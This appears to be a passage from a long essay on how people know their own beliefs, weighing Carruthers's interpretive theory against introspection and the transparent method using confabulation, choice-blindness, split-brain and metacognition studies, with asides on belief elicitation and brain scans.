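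Carruthers's main evidence comes from experiments on confabulation, in which people sincerely report attitudes they apparently don't have. Such mistakes suggest that people interpret themselves at least some of the time. Anyone who thinks people also introspect their beliefs must therefore hold that people use two methods, and Carruthers complains that nobody has given a principled account of when they use each. He also thinks it is easy to see why evolution would favour reading other people's minds, but not why it would add a separate mechanism for reading one's own.

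Peters answers that the experiments show at most that people *often* lack direct access to their attitudes. To support the stronger claim that they *always* lack it, Carruthers argues that his theory is simpler. But simplicity is a reason to prefer his theory only if a second way of knowing one's attitudes would need extra machinery.

A reply published alongside Carruthers's essay raises a different difficulty. Suppose Nadia hears herself think "university fees should not go up". To conclude that she believes it, she seems to need some reason to think that her inner speech matches her beliefs, and she could check that only if she had some other way to know her beliefs. But Nadia has never compared her husband's beliefs directly with his words either, and she has still learned that people mostly say what they think, a lesson she could apply to herself.

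### What each account predicts

Researchers could test these accounts against each other by studying people who have lost one ability to illness or injury but kept the other. The table shows which cases each account allows.

| Account | Self-knowledge lost, mindreading intact | Mindreading lost, self-knowledge intact |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | Yes | Yes |
| One faculty, two channels | Yes, if the inner channel fails | No, if the faculty itself fails |
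| Introspection first | No | Yes |
| Mindreading turned on oneself | No | No |

Goldman's account rules out the case in the middle column because simulation relies on introspection. If Nadia couldn't tell how she reacted to imagining her husband's situation, she would have nothing to attribute to him. Carruthers's account allows neither case, since knowing one's own mind and reading other people's depend on the same faculty. But someone who lost only their inner speech would have less evidence about themselves and would still read others as well as before. A patient would therefore count clearly against Carruthers only if they lost self-knowledge but kept that evidence.

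Nichols and Stich think that autism and schizophrenia provide a case of each kind, though other researchers dispute their reading of the data.

The accounts also differ about how self-knowledge develops in childhood. Nichols and Stich expect the monitoring mechanism to work well before mindreading is fully developed, and Goldman also expects self-knowledge to come first. But Wellman and colleagues pooled the false-belief studies and found that children's judgements about their own false beliefs improved at the same ages as their judgements about other people's. Peters takes this as evidence against both theories.

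Carruthers, who might have welcomed the result, argued in 2009 that data from childhood don't help to settle the question. One reason for caution is that the typical test asks about a past belief. A child opens a sweet tube, finds pencils inside and has to say what she thought was in it before. She no longer has that belief, so a mechanism that copied her current beliefs couldn't supply it. She could therefore fail the test and still know what she believes now.

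### The transparent method

All four accounts give Nadia some source of information about her mind. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed, in a book published in 1982 after his death, that people often answer questions about their beliefs without considering their minds at all. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider armies and governments, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Richard Moran describes the question about one's belief as "transparent" to the question about the world. The transparent method is to answer "Do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. (Carruthers, confusingly, uses "transparent" for any access that doesn't involve interpretation.)

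Suppose Nadia's husband asks on Saturday whether she believes the chemist's will be open tomorrow. She remembers a sign on the door giving Sunday hours of ten to two, concludes that the shop will be open, and says she believes it will. But the owner changed the hours last week, and the shop is now closed on Sundays. Nadia has reported her belief correctly, even though the belief is false.

Byrne puts the method as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. To apply the rule to the chemist's, Nadia must take it that the shop will be open, and taking it that the shop will be open is believing it. So when she concludes "I believe it will be open", she is right about her belief, even if the owner has changed the hours. This works only in the first person. If she followed the rule "if p, believe that my husband believes that p", she would go wrong whenever he hadn't seen the sign. The rule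 doesn't require any means of inspecting inner states, so a system that lacks one could follow it, perhaps including a language model.

But it looks like a terrible inference. The fact that the shop is open is no evidence that Nadia believes it is, since thousands of shops she has never heard of are open. Another philosopher, Matthew Boyle, has called such reasoning "mad". Byrne accepts that the premise is poor evidence but thinks the rule can produce knowledge anyway. His example is someone who reasons from the false premise that Carruthers was born in Uganda to the conclusion that they believe he was. Their conclusion passes one common test of knowledge, which is that they couldn't easily have been wrong.

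Carruthers thinks the method works for perception but not for belief. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports his argument as a dilemma about someone who asks herself whether whales are mammals. If the answer comes to her as a sentence in inner speech, something has to interpret the sentence, so the method is no longer an alternative to interpretation. If it comes as a judgement without words or images, whatever applies the rule has to detect that she is making a judgement, or it might apply the rule to something she is merely supposing. But a system that could detect her judgements would be an inner sense, which the method was meant to do without.

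Peters replies that ordinary reasoning would face the same problem. To infer that whales produce milk from the fact that they are mammals, a person has to judge that they are mammals, not just suppose it, but they don't have to notice that they are judging. If they did, infants who can't yet think about beliefs couldn't draw even simple inferences. Peters sees no reason why inferring "I believe that whales are mammals" should require noticing the judgement either. This seems to me the right answer to the dilemma's second half, because Carruthers himself doesn't think that reasoning in general needs an inner sense.

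### Where the method struggles

The method is least reliable for beliefs that people profess but don't act on. When Henrik asks himself whether he believes that women are as good at engineering as men, he considers the research, concludes that they are, and reports that he believes it. The procedure doesn't lead him to consider that he checks the women's calculations twice. Marta presumably did the same when her friend asked about the loan. She thought about Paul, not about her budget, and said "Of course".

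Byrne has claimed that the rule always makes its own conclusion true. Peters thinks this goes too far, because biases and other influences can stop a judgement from turning into a belief. He still regards the method as reliable, because judgements usually go with beliefs and many are just recollections of something the person already believed. But if Peters is right, the method directly reads out a judgement. How much that reveals about Henrik's belief depends on whether belief is the record he draws on when he talks or the whole pattern of what he does.

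Past beliefs are also a problem for the transparent method. Suppose the firm in Lyon turns out to have been sound, and a year later someone asks Nadia whether she had believed it was in trouble. Considering whether it was in trouble would give her the wrong answer, because she now knows it wasn't. She has to remember what she thought, or infer it from having refused the job. Small children who say they knew all along that the sweet tube contained pencils answer as if they were applying the transparent method to their past beliefs.

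Even for present beliefs, using the method can create the belief that the person reports. If Nadia has never thought about whether the chemist's sells umbrellas, asking whether she believes it does may lead her to form an opinion on the spot. Her answer is then true when she gives it, but it doesn't show that she held the belief before the question.

Desires don't fit the rule. "Do I want to live in Lyon?" isn't the same question as "Do I live in Lyon?" or "Will I live in Lyon?" The nearest question about the world is whether living there would be good, but Nadia might think it would be good for her and still not want to go. Carruthers can more easily explain how people know some of their desires, since he thinks people are directly aware of current feelings of wanting and liking.

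### How the method could grow out of mindreading

Philosophers who accept the transparent method usually assume that people go straight from "p" to "I believe that p". Carruthers could answer that inner speech and interpretation come in between. Peters therefore tries to explain how children could develop the direct step using abilities they already need to understand other people.

Children learn early that they can find out what someone believes about something by asking them about it. If a child applies this method to herself, she will ask whether the chocolate is in the green cupboard when she wonders whether she believes it is there. This explains why she thinks about where the chocolate is, but not why she then concludes anything about her own beliefs.

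For the second step, Peters starts from the false-belief test. He uses a marble in a box, but the same point can be made with Maxi's chocolate. A child who passes understands that people act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Now someone asks her to fetch the chocolate. She goes to the green cupboard, and when they ask why, she says, "Because it's in there." She takes herself to be acting on a fact, although she thinks everyone else acts on beliefs.

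If she decides that she is an exception, sooner or later she will find a cupboard empty, and other people will tell her that she only *thought* the chocolate was there. The easiest way to make sense of this is to accept that whatever she takes to be the case is what she believes. After that, she can go straight from "the chocolate is in the green cupboard" to "I believe that it is". She needs the reasoning only once, and all of this may happen unconsciously.

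On this account, people need mindreading to develop self-knowledge, as Carruthers says, but they don't have to interpret themselves once they have learned the shortcut as children. The account also fits the finding that children come to understand their own false beliefs and other people's at about the same age. Peters suggests that something like Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism could carry out the direct step. The child would then build a mechanism that Nichols and Stich thought developed separately from mindreading.

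Peters's argument that people use this shortcut is less convincing than the account of how they could acquire it. The argument relies on evidence that the mind prefers easy methods to hard ones, and on the claim that a direct step is easier than interpreting inner speech. That makes the shortcut plausible, but Carruthers describes interpretation as swift and unconscious, so the shortcut might save little effort. Peters limits the argument to beliefs involved in conscious thinking and accepts that people may often discover their other attitudes by interpreting themselves.

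### Too much introspection, or too little

Carruthers holds that people introspect their perceptions and images but not their beliefs, a compromise that has critics on both sides. Langland-Hassan (2009), in *Metacognition without introspection*, argues that Carruthers concedes too much to introspection, because the system he describes for reading other people's minds could handle every kind of self-knowledge, including knowledge of what one sees or imagines, without any special introspective access.

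Byrne also thinks that people's knowledge of what they perceive is harder to explain than Carruthers suggests. Carruthers has people go from "there is a red tomato there" to "I see a red tomato". But someone with their eyes shut might know that there is a ripe tomato in front of them because they are holding it, and the same step would lead them to conclude falsely that they see it. Carruthers answers that what vision represents has distinctive features, by which the mindreading faculty can recognise it as seen. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Byrne finds this insightful, but sees no argument in the book that the mindreading faculty has to be involved.

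Ori Friedman and Adam Petrashek think Carruthers concedes too little. Suppose Louise is an expert on British history, and you conclude that she knows the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. To reach that conclusion, your mindreading faculty has to draw on your own belief about the date. If it can use that belief to understand Louise, they argue, it should be able to attribute it to you too, without interpreting anything.

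Byrne thinks that this argument confuses two meanings of "access to a belief". The faculty may have access to *what* you believe, that the battle was in 1066, without having access to the fact *that* you believe it. It needs only the date to understand Louise, but the date is also all that the transparent method needs. A faculty that had the date and followed Byrne's own rule could conclude "I believe that the battle was in 1066" without interpreting any inner speech. So Friedman and Petrashek could be right that your beliefs are easy to attribute to you, even though their argument as it stands doesn't prove it.

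## What experiments show about people's self-knowledge

Nadia's husband can ask her what she thinks of the firm or why she turned the job down. Accounts of self-knowledge disagree mainly about how she answers the first question, but the most famous experiments tested people's answers to the second kind. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether someone who is wrong about the causes of an attitude might also be wrong about the attitude itself.

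### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

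In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some answers nobody said so, and for others many more students said so than the pairs had probably influenced.

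Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice. If so, outsiders should give much the same explanations. The researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. But 86% of the students who had read the description said it increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect.

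Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in these studies. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who explained her answer of "Tide" by saying that her mother used it may also have been partly right, since the word pair might have influenced only people who already had some reason to think of Tide. Critics who reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows found that its participants had some access to what had influenced them.

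Defenders of introspection mainly reply that a shopper can be wrong about why she prefers a pair of stockings and still know which pair she prefers. Nichols and Stich expect this because, on their account, people use mindreading to explain their own behaviour and a separate mechanism to report their beliefs. Nisbett and Wilson themselves distinguish knowing an attitude from knowing that it has changed. They cite an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which writing essays against their own views shifted students' opinions. The students reported their new opinions but said they had held them a week earlier, when their opinions had been different.

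In a study by Valins and Ray, people who feared snakes looked at slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds weren't their heartbeat, but they didn't report being any less afraid. Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in most comparable studies, where people's behaviour or bodily responses changed but their reported feelings did not. The people in the snake study may have been wrong about how afraid they were, or they may have been just as afraid but a little braver, in which case their reports were correct.

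### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found that people sometimes give reasons for choices they didn't make (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%.

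The researchers called this choice blindness. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had been handed, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as her smile, when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces that had not been swapped.

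Introspectionists can answer that these people misremembered a choice they had made seconds earlier. No account of self-knowledge claims that people keep a lasting record of every choice. Someone who looks at the new face and praises her hair may be truthfully reporting what they like about it now. People also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action.

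Mistakes about moral opinions are harder to explain away. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail ought to be *forbidden* now seemed to have agreed that it ought to be *permitted*. Participants detected just under half of the reversals. Some 69% of participants missed at least one, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when participants had completely agreed or disagreed with a statement, they missed almost a third of the reversals.

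One could conclude that people who don't notice such a reversal had no real attitude to begin with. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to accept this because it would mean that about half of Swedes have no settled view on the most visible moral issues of the day. A dispositionalist can make the milder claim that someone who would argue either way, depending on which answer they think they gave, is in between the two opinions, much as Henrik is in between believing and not believing in equality.

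The altered answers can also become people's real opinions. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people rate policies on a tablet, which then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted 52% of the changes. A few minutes later, they rated the same policies again. Where they had accepted a change, 73% of their new answers were on the opposite side from their original view, compared with 11% where the tablet had changed nothing. A week later, the figures were 41% and 12%. In the first follow-up, people who had explained the altered answer shifted about 10 points further on a 100-point scale than those who had only confirmed it. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

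Many of the later answers may therefore have been accurate reports of new opinions. The transparent method would produce such reports, because people using it find out whether they favour a policy by considering the policy itself, and there are good arguments on both sides. The altered form leads them to argue for one side, and doing so convinces them.

Carruthers plausibly argues that people accept the altered form because they treat it as evidence about their own minds, just as they would treat another person's form as evidence about that person. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) suggests that participants unconsciously reason that either the altered answers reflect their true attitudes or they have made several large errors. When the researchers used a conjuring trick on paper, American voters corrected only 12% of the changes. They corrected 41% under a less magical procedure, where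 they could more easily attribute the changes to a malfunction.

But people who had direct access to their opinions might also give way to strong evidence, just as someone who clearly remembers locking a door may doubt the memory when they find it open. Confidence ratings suggest that something in the participants resisted the changes. In Strandberg and colleagues' first experiment, average confidence in the original answer was 70 out of 100 where people corrected the change and 56 where they accepted it. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina by Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), found that people were less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

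The Argentine team also found no change in how people intended to vote. By contrast, in a Swedish election study, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), researchers altered an average of 6.8 answers for each of 113 people. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% of participants accepted a total that put them in the opposing political camp. Afterwards, 10% switched their voting intention from one coalition to the other, and another 19% became undecided. About half of those who kept their voting intention mentioned their political identity or how they had voted before. They may have been weighing one piece of evidence about themselves against another, though this is also a sensible thing to tell an experimenter.

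### Explaining the other hemisphere's choice

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the largest connection between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere processes the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand (Gazzaniga, 1998). In most of these patients, only the left hemisphere can speak.

In Gazzaniga's best-known experiment, a split-brain patient's left hemisphere was shown a chicken claw and the right a snow scene. The patient then pointed to cards that both hemispheres could see, choosing a chicken with the right hand and a shovel, which goes with snow, with the left. *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* recounts that the experimenter asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had no information about the snow, but the patient immediately answered that you need a shovel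 to clean out the chicken shed.

Every account of self-knowledge allows for this mistake, because the operation had cut off the speaking hemisphere from the decision, and a mechanism that copies beliefs can't copy those it can't reach. The ease with which the patient gave an explanation is more awkward for introspectionists. If people normally introspect their decisions, we might expect the patient to have noticed that something was missing and said "I don't know". Carruthers can say that the patient noticed nothing unusual because people interpret themselves all the time. But the experimenter had asked *why*, and Nichols and Stich agree that people answer that question by interpretation.

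The silent hemisphere may have attitudes of its own. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes a boy, P. S., whose right hemisphere couldn't speak but could spell answers with Scrabble letters. The researchers asked questions aloud but showed the key word only to the right hemisphere. P. S. couldn't name the key words, so his speaking hemisphere evidently didn't know what the questions were. When the researchers asked what job he would pick, his right hemisphere spelled "automobile race", although he had often said he would be a draftsman. His spoken answers alone would not have revealed this other answer. However, his right hemisphere was unusually good with language, and the researchers warned against assuming that other people's are similar.

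### Nodding at one's own thoughts

In 2003 Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty published experiments in which students nodded or shook their heads while listening to an editorial, supposedly to test the headphones. Nodding made the students agree more when the arguments were strong and less when they were weak. This suggests that nodding made them more confident in whatever they were thinking, including their criticisms of the weak arguments.

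Carruthers counts this as evidence that people interpret their own behaviour. We would take another person's nod as a sign of confidence, and on his account the students' mindreading faculties interpreted their own nods the same way. But nodding might have *made* the students more confident, in which case their reports were right. Their opinions of the editorial also changed, which suggests that the new confidence was real. Carruthers could reply that the students relied more on their thoughts because they took themselves to be confident. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to find people who said they were more confident but didn't act on it.

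### Does confidence track accuracy?

Experiments that find people making mistakes about their own minds show that self-knowledge can fail, but not how good it usually is. One way to measure how good it is is to test whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Researchers call this tendency metacognitive sensitivity.

Suppose Ines answers 100 quiz questions and says after each whether she is sure. She gets 70 right and is sure of 56 of those (80%). She is also sure of 9 of her 30 wrong answers (30%). Now pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

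- The chance that she was sure only of the right one is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
- The chance that she was sure of both or of neither is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.
- Counting ties as half gives a score of 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75.

A score of 0.5 would mean that her confidence was unrelated to her accuracy, and a score of 1 would mean that it separated right from wrong answers perfectly. The score does not measure overconfidence. Someone who was sure of every answer would score 0.5 even if they got 99 questions right.

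The score also tends to be higher on easier tasks, which makes it hard to compare people. Researchers who study perception therefore first calculate d′, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced a matching measure, meta-d′. It is the d′ that would produce the person's confidence ratings if those ratings reflected all the information behind the answers. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.75, so the ratings didn't reflect all of that information.

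People are often more confident in their better choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found this. But this finding doesn't show how people judge how confident to be. Carruthers thinks they rely on cues such as how easily an answer comes to mind, according to *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* (Rimkevičius, 2020), which defends Carruthers's theory. Ines might also judge her confidence by considering how good her evidence is, as the transparent method recommends.

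Louise Goupil and colleagues found that 12- and 18-month-olds behaved differently depending on how uncertain they were. Rimkevičius replies that uncertainty can affect an infant's behavior without the infant having any thought about being uncertain. Marta's doubts about the loan likewise affected her budget before she knew she had them.

### How much do people know about their own choices?

Morris and colleagues tested how well people know the causes of their choices, which Nisbett and Wilson had also studied. In their main experiments, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants said how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. The researchers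 then fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate the weights participants had used.

As a simplified example, suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for kitchen quality, while home B scores 0.5 and 1. Home A is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715 and home B is worth 0.575, so this person chooses A. With enough choices like this, researchers can use a model to estimate the person's weights.

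People's reports matched the estimated weights well. The average correlations, where 1 is a perfect match, were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Around half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the correlations for homes only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing their overall method. Between 35% and 47% got it completely right, compared with about 17% by chance.

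These results surprised experts. The team described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a 2024 study of how parents choose schools, gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the usual range in earlier research.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report their reasons accurately when the real causes were noticeable and plausible, as with the size of a home rather than the position of a pair of stockings. But they thought people reached these reports by using general theories about what causes what, so a well-informed observer should do as well. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The people who had made the choices still did better, though they weren't paid for accuracy. Their average correlations were higher by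 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights for homes and five times as much for films.

This is good evidence for privileged access, at least in a task that suited it, with the attributes laid out in a table and people told to pay attention to how they were choosing. They may also have drawn on what they already knew about themselves, though experience of choosing homes or films made no difference to accuracy, and neither did an observer's similarity to the chooser. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues have since studied whether language models can describe what drives their decisions (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025).

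If people know their own attitudes better than observers do, that is weaker evidence for introspection than it may seem, because people also have more evidence about themselves. Someone who thinks "that kitchen is awful" forty times in an hour has heard forty remarks that no observer heard. Carruthers agrees that people have this extra evidence, so to argue against him, researchers would need to show that people know thoughts for which they have no such evidence.

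The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has collected reports that may be of this kind. His participants carry a beeper that goes off at random, and they write down what was in their minds just before. Some describe a definite thought without words or images. According to Rimkevičius, Carruthers replies that people forget fleeting images or fail to mention them. He also replies that the reports are inconsistent, since some people never describe such thoughts and others later take back what they said. Both replies have some force, but they make his theory hard to test, because no report could count against it if a wordless thought can always be explained as a forgotten image.

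### Autism and schizophrenia

Nichols and Stich argued that autism and schizophrenia show mindreading and self-knowledge can be damaged separately, which would count against Carruthers. They thought people with autism have trouble understanding others but still know their own minds. People with schizophrenia who have passivity symptoms feel that someone else is producing their actions or thoughts, and Nichols and Stich took them to have intact mindreading but a broken mechanism for monitoring their own minds.

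Carruthers thinks that people with autism have difficulty knowing both their own minds and other people's. He attributes passivity symptoms to a fault in a more basic system, which compares the feedback the brain expects from a movement with the feedback it gets. When that comparison goes wrong, someone's own movement can feel like another person's. The system doesn't represent beliefs or intentions, so a fault in it isn't evidence for or against a separate mechanism for knowing one's own beliefs.

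Later studies of autism mostly support him, though he was involved in them. Williams and colleagues found that autistic people were worse than others at spotting a lie. Nicholson and colleagues (2019) then compared mindreading with two kinds of metacognitive task. Whether or not they were autistic, people who did worse at mindreading also tended to do worse on explicit tasks, which require people to judge their own uncertainty. There was no such link for implicit tasks, in which uncertainty only has to influence what people do, and autistic people did as well on these as anyone else.

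Rimkevičius takes this to show that the explicit tasks measure self-knowledge and the implicit ones measure ordinary decision-making. The division is plausible, but it excludes from the evidence about self-knowledge the one result in which autistic people showed no difficulty. A correlation between two abilities also doesn't show that one faculty produces both. Goldman would expect the same link, because on his account people need introspection to simulate others. Someone who thought a single faculty detects a person's own beliefs through an inner channel would expect it too.

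Peters discusses a patient whose hands both made inappropriate movements. The patient said that the right hand's movements were intentional but denied intending the left hand's. If the patient's mindreading was working, the patient should have recognised both hands' movements as alike, and if it wasn't, the patient should have been confused about much more. Rimkevičius admits that this is hard for Carruthers to explain, but points out that it is also hard for monitoring theories, because a broken monitoring mechanism should have affected both hands too.

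### Which accounts fit the results

Nichols and Stich can accept the stockings and shovel results, but choice blindness is a problem for their theory. If the monitoring mechanism can copy "the government ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail" from the Belief Box, people who see the opposite answer on their form ought to object. Perhaps they don't consult the mechanism, or perhaps there was nothing in the box to copy. Either way, the mechanism is less useful than Nichols and Stich suggested. The newer work on autism also removes one of their main reasons for thinking it is separate from mindreading.

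An account with one faculty and an inner channel explains the results better. The faculty would receive the person's own opinion from inside and the marks on the form from outside, and it could reasonably give more weight to the form when the opinion was weak. This would explain why people corrected the answers they had been more confident about, and why the Argentines were less confident in altered answers when they didn't notice the change. Carruthers can explain the same results if the evidence people interpreted included a weak feeling that something was wrong.

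His theory correctly predicted that misleading evidence would mislead people about themselves. But his opponents already accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, and none of these experiments shows that they *always* do. The results are clearer evidence against a stronger version of the theory, which says that people know no more about their own choices than a careful observer could.

These experiments give little evidence against the transparent method, partly because hardly anyone tested it. They covered preferences, moral and political opinions, feelings and reasons. None showed anyone misreporting an ordinary factual belief, such as the belief that the chemist's is open on Sunday.

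## Reading another person's belief from behaviour, bets and brain scans

Nadia has turned down the job in Lyon without telling her husband why. He can try to work out the reason from her behaviour, but he may know things she doesn't. If he heard this morning that the firm has found a new investor, he may wonder why she refused a sound employer, forgetting that she hasn't heard the news. He has credited her with his own knowledge, which psychologists call an egocentric error. Three-year-olds make the same mistake about Maxi's chocolate, and one well-known experiment suggested that adults make it too.

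### Where will Vicki look?

Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, gave adults a story to read about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in one of four containers, a blue one, and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all four so that a red one stands where the blue one had been. Some participants read that the violin was now in the red container, some that it was in the purple one, and the rest only that Denise had moved it. Participants then judged how likely Vicki was to look first in each container.

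Vicki doesn't know that Denise has moved anything, so what the participants know about the violin shouldn't affect where they expect Vicki to look. But people who knew it was in the red container gave Vicki a 34% chance of looking there first, compared with 23% among those who didn't know where it was. Knowing it was in the purple container didn't significantly change the chance people gave to purple. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's own knowledge distorts their view of someone else's belief when that person could plausibly look in the place they know to be correct.

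The original study had only about 50 people in each group. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) reports seven larger versions, with 3,074 people in all. Birch and Bloom's difference of 11 percentage points was 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The new experiments combined gave a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, or about 5 points. In the largest, with around 300 people per group, the figures were 22% and 17%. One of the seven found no effect.

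Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt count this as a failure to replicate, because a study the size of the original would have had only a 17% chance of detecting an effect this small. Knowledge of where the violin was can't explain why people in one of their experiments also gave the red container higher ratings when they knew the violin was in the purple one, and even when the story never mentioned Denise moving it.

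So the average adult makes this error only slightly, at least in this story. Some people may make it more than others. *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty* cites studies in which adults from higher social classes, from individualistic cultures or with poorer language skills did worse at mindreading. The error is also hard to notice while making it, because Nadia's husband would feel that he was thinking about her and not about the news. A language model that translates another model's activations into sentences could likewise add information of its own.

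### Paying people for their honest opinion

Even if Nadia's husband allows for what she doesn't know, her behaviour depends on what she wants as well as what she believes. Economists deal with this by paying people in a way that should make them want to report their degree of belief accurately. Asking people what they would pay for a betting ticket isn't ideal, because someone who hopes for a bargain may name a low price.

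Suppose Ines is 70% sure that her train will be late. An economist asks her how likely that is, as a number between 0 and 1, and pays her that number in euros if the train is late and one minus that number if it isn't. Under this rule, Ines can expect to earn more by exaggerating. Reporting 0.7 earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 euros on average, while reporting 1 earns her 0.70.

The Brier rule, named after a meteorologist who in 1950 proposed a way to score weather forecasts, removes this temptation by squaring the error. If Ines reports r, she gets 1 − (1 − r)² when the train is late and 1 − r² when it is on time. The table shows what she can expect to get from different reports, given that she is 70% sure.

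| Ines's report | Payment if late | Payment if on time | Average, Brier rule | Average, obvious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Ines earns the most on average under the Brier rule by reporting her actual degree of belief, whatever it is. If her degree of belief is p and she reports r, her average payment is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². Her report affects only the last term, which reduces her payment unless r equals p.

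This reasoning assumes that Ines cares about the payment and has no other stake in her answer or in the train. Marta would be a worse subject because she has a stake in whether Paul repays the loan. If an economist offered her up to 1,000 euros for her estimate of the probability that he will, she would have a reason to report too low a number. A lower number pays more if he defaults, which is when she would need the money. She might also report too high a number out of loyalty, especially if Paul could see it.

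The rule also assumes that Ines is neutral about risk, meaning that each extra cent is worth as much to her as the last. If four times the money were only twice as good to her, she would do best to report about 0.65, because moving towards 0.5 makes the two possible payments more equal. Economists can avoid this problem by using her score as her chance of winning a fixed prize. She should then report 0.7, as long as she wants to win and weighs the chances correctly.

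A practical weakness is that Ines has little reason to think hard about which number is right, because a small error, such as reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7, lowers her average payment by only one cent in the euro. The economist must also be able to find out what happened. She can do that for trains or for whether Sofia's next calculation contains a mistake, but a bet on whether women are as good at engineering as men can't be settled in the same way.

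Payment can make people willing to say what they believe, but it can't make them know what they believe. In April Marta sincerely thought Paul would pay, and she might have reported a probability of 0.95 while leaving his 2,000 euros out of her budget. The risk of losing money might have made her as cautious in the bet as she was in the budget. If it hadn't, a dispositionalist would say that the economist had measured one part of a mixed pattern, in which her report fitted the belief that Paul would pay and her budget didn't.

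### True, false or undecidable

Brain scans seem to avoid both problems, because they don't depend on people being honest or knowing what they believe. Most of the research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each typically more than two millimetres across.

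In *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty* (2007), Harris, Sheth and Cohen scanned 14 adults while they judged written statements to be true, false or undecidable. The statements covered seven subjects, including geography, religion, ethics and the participants' own lives. Scientific American's *Adam's Maxim and Spinoza's Conjecture* reprints two of the mathematical statements, "(2 + 6) + 8 = 16" and "62 can be evenly divided by 9". Activity differed between the three kinds of judgement in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex and in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

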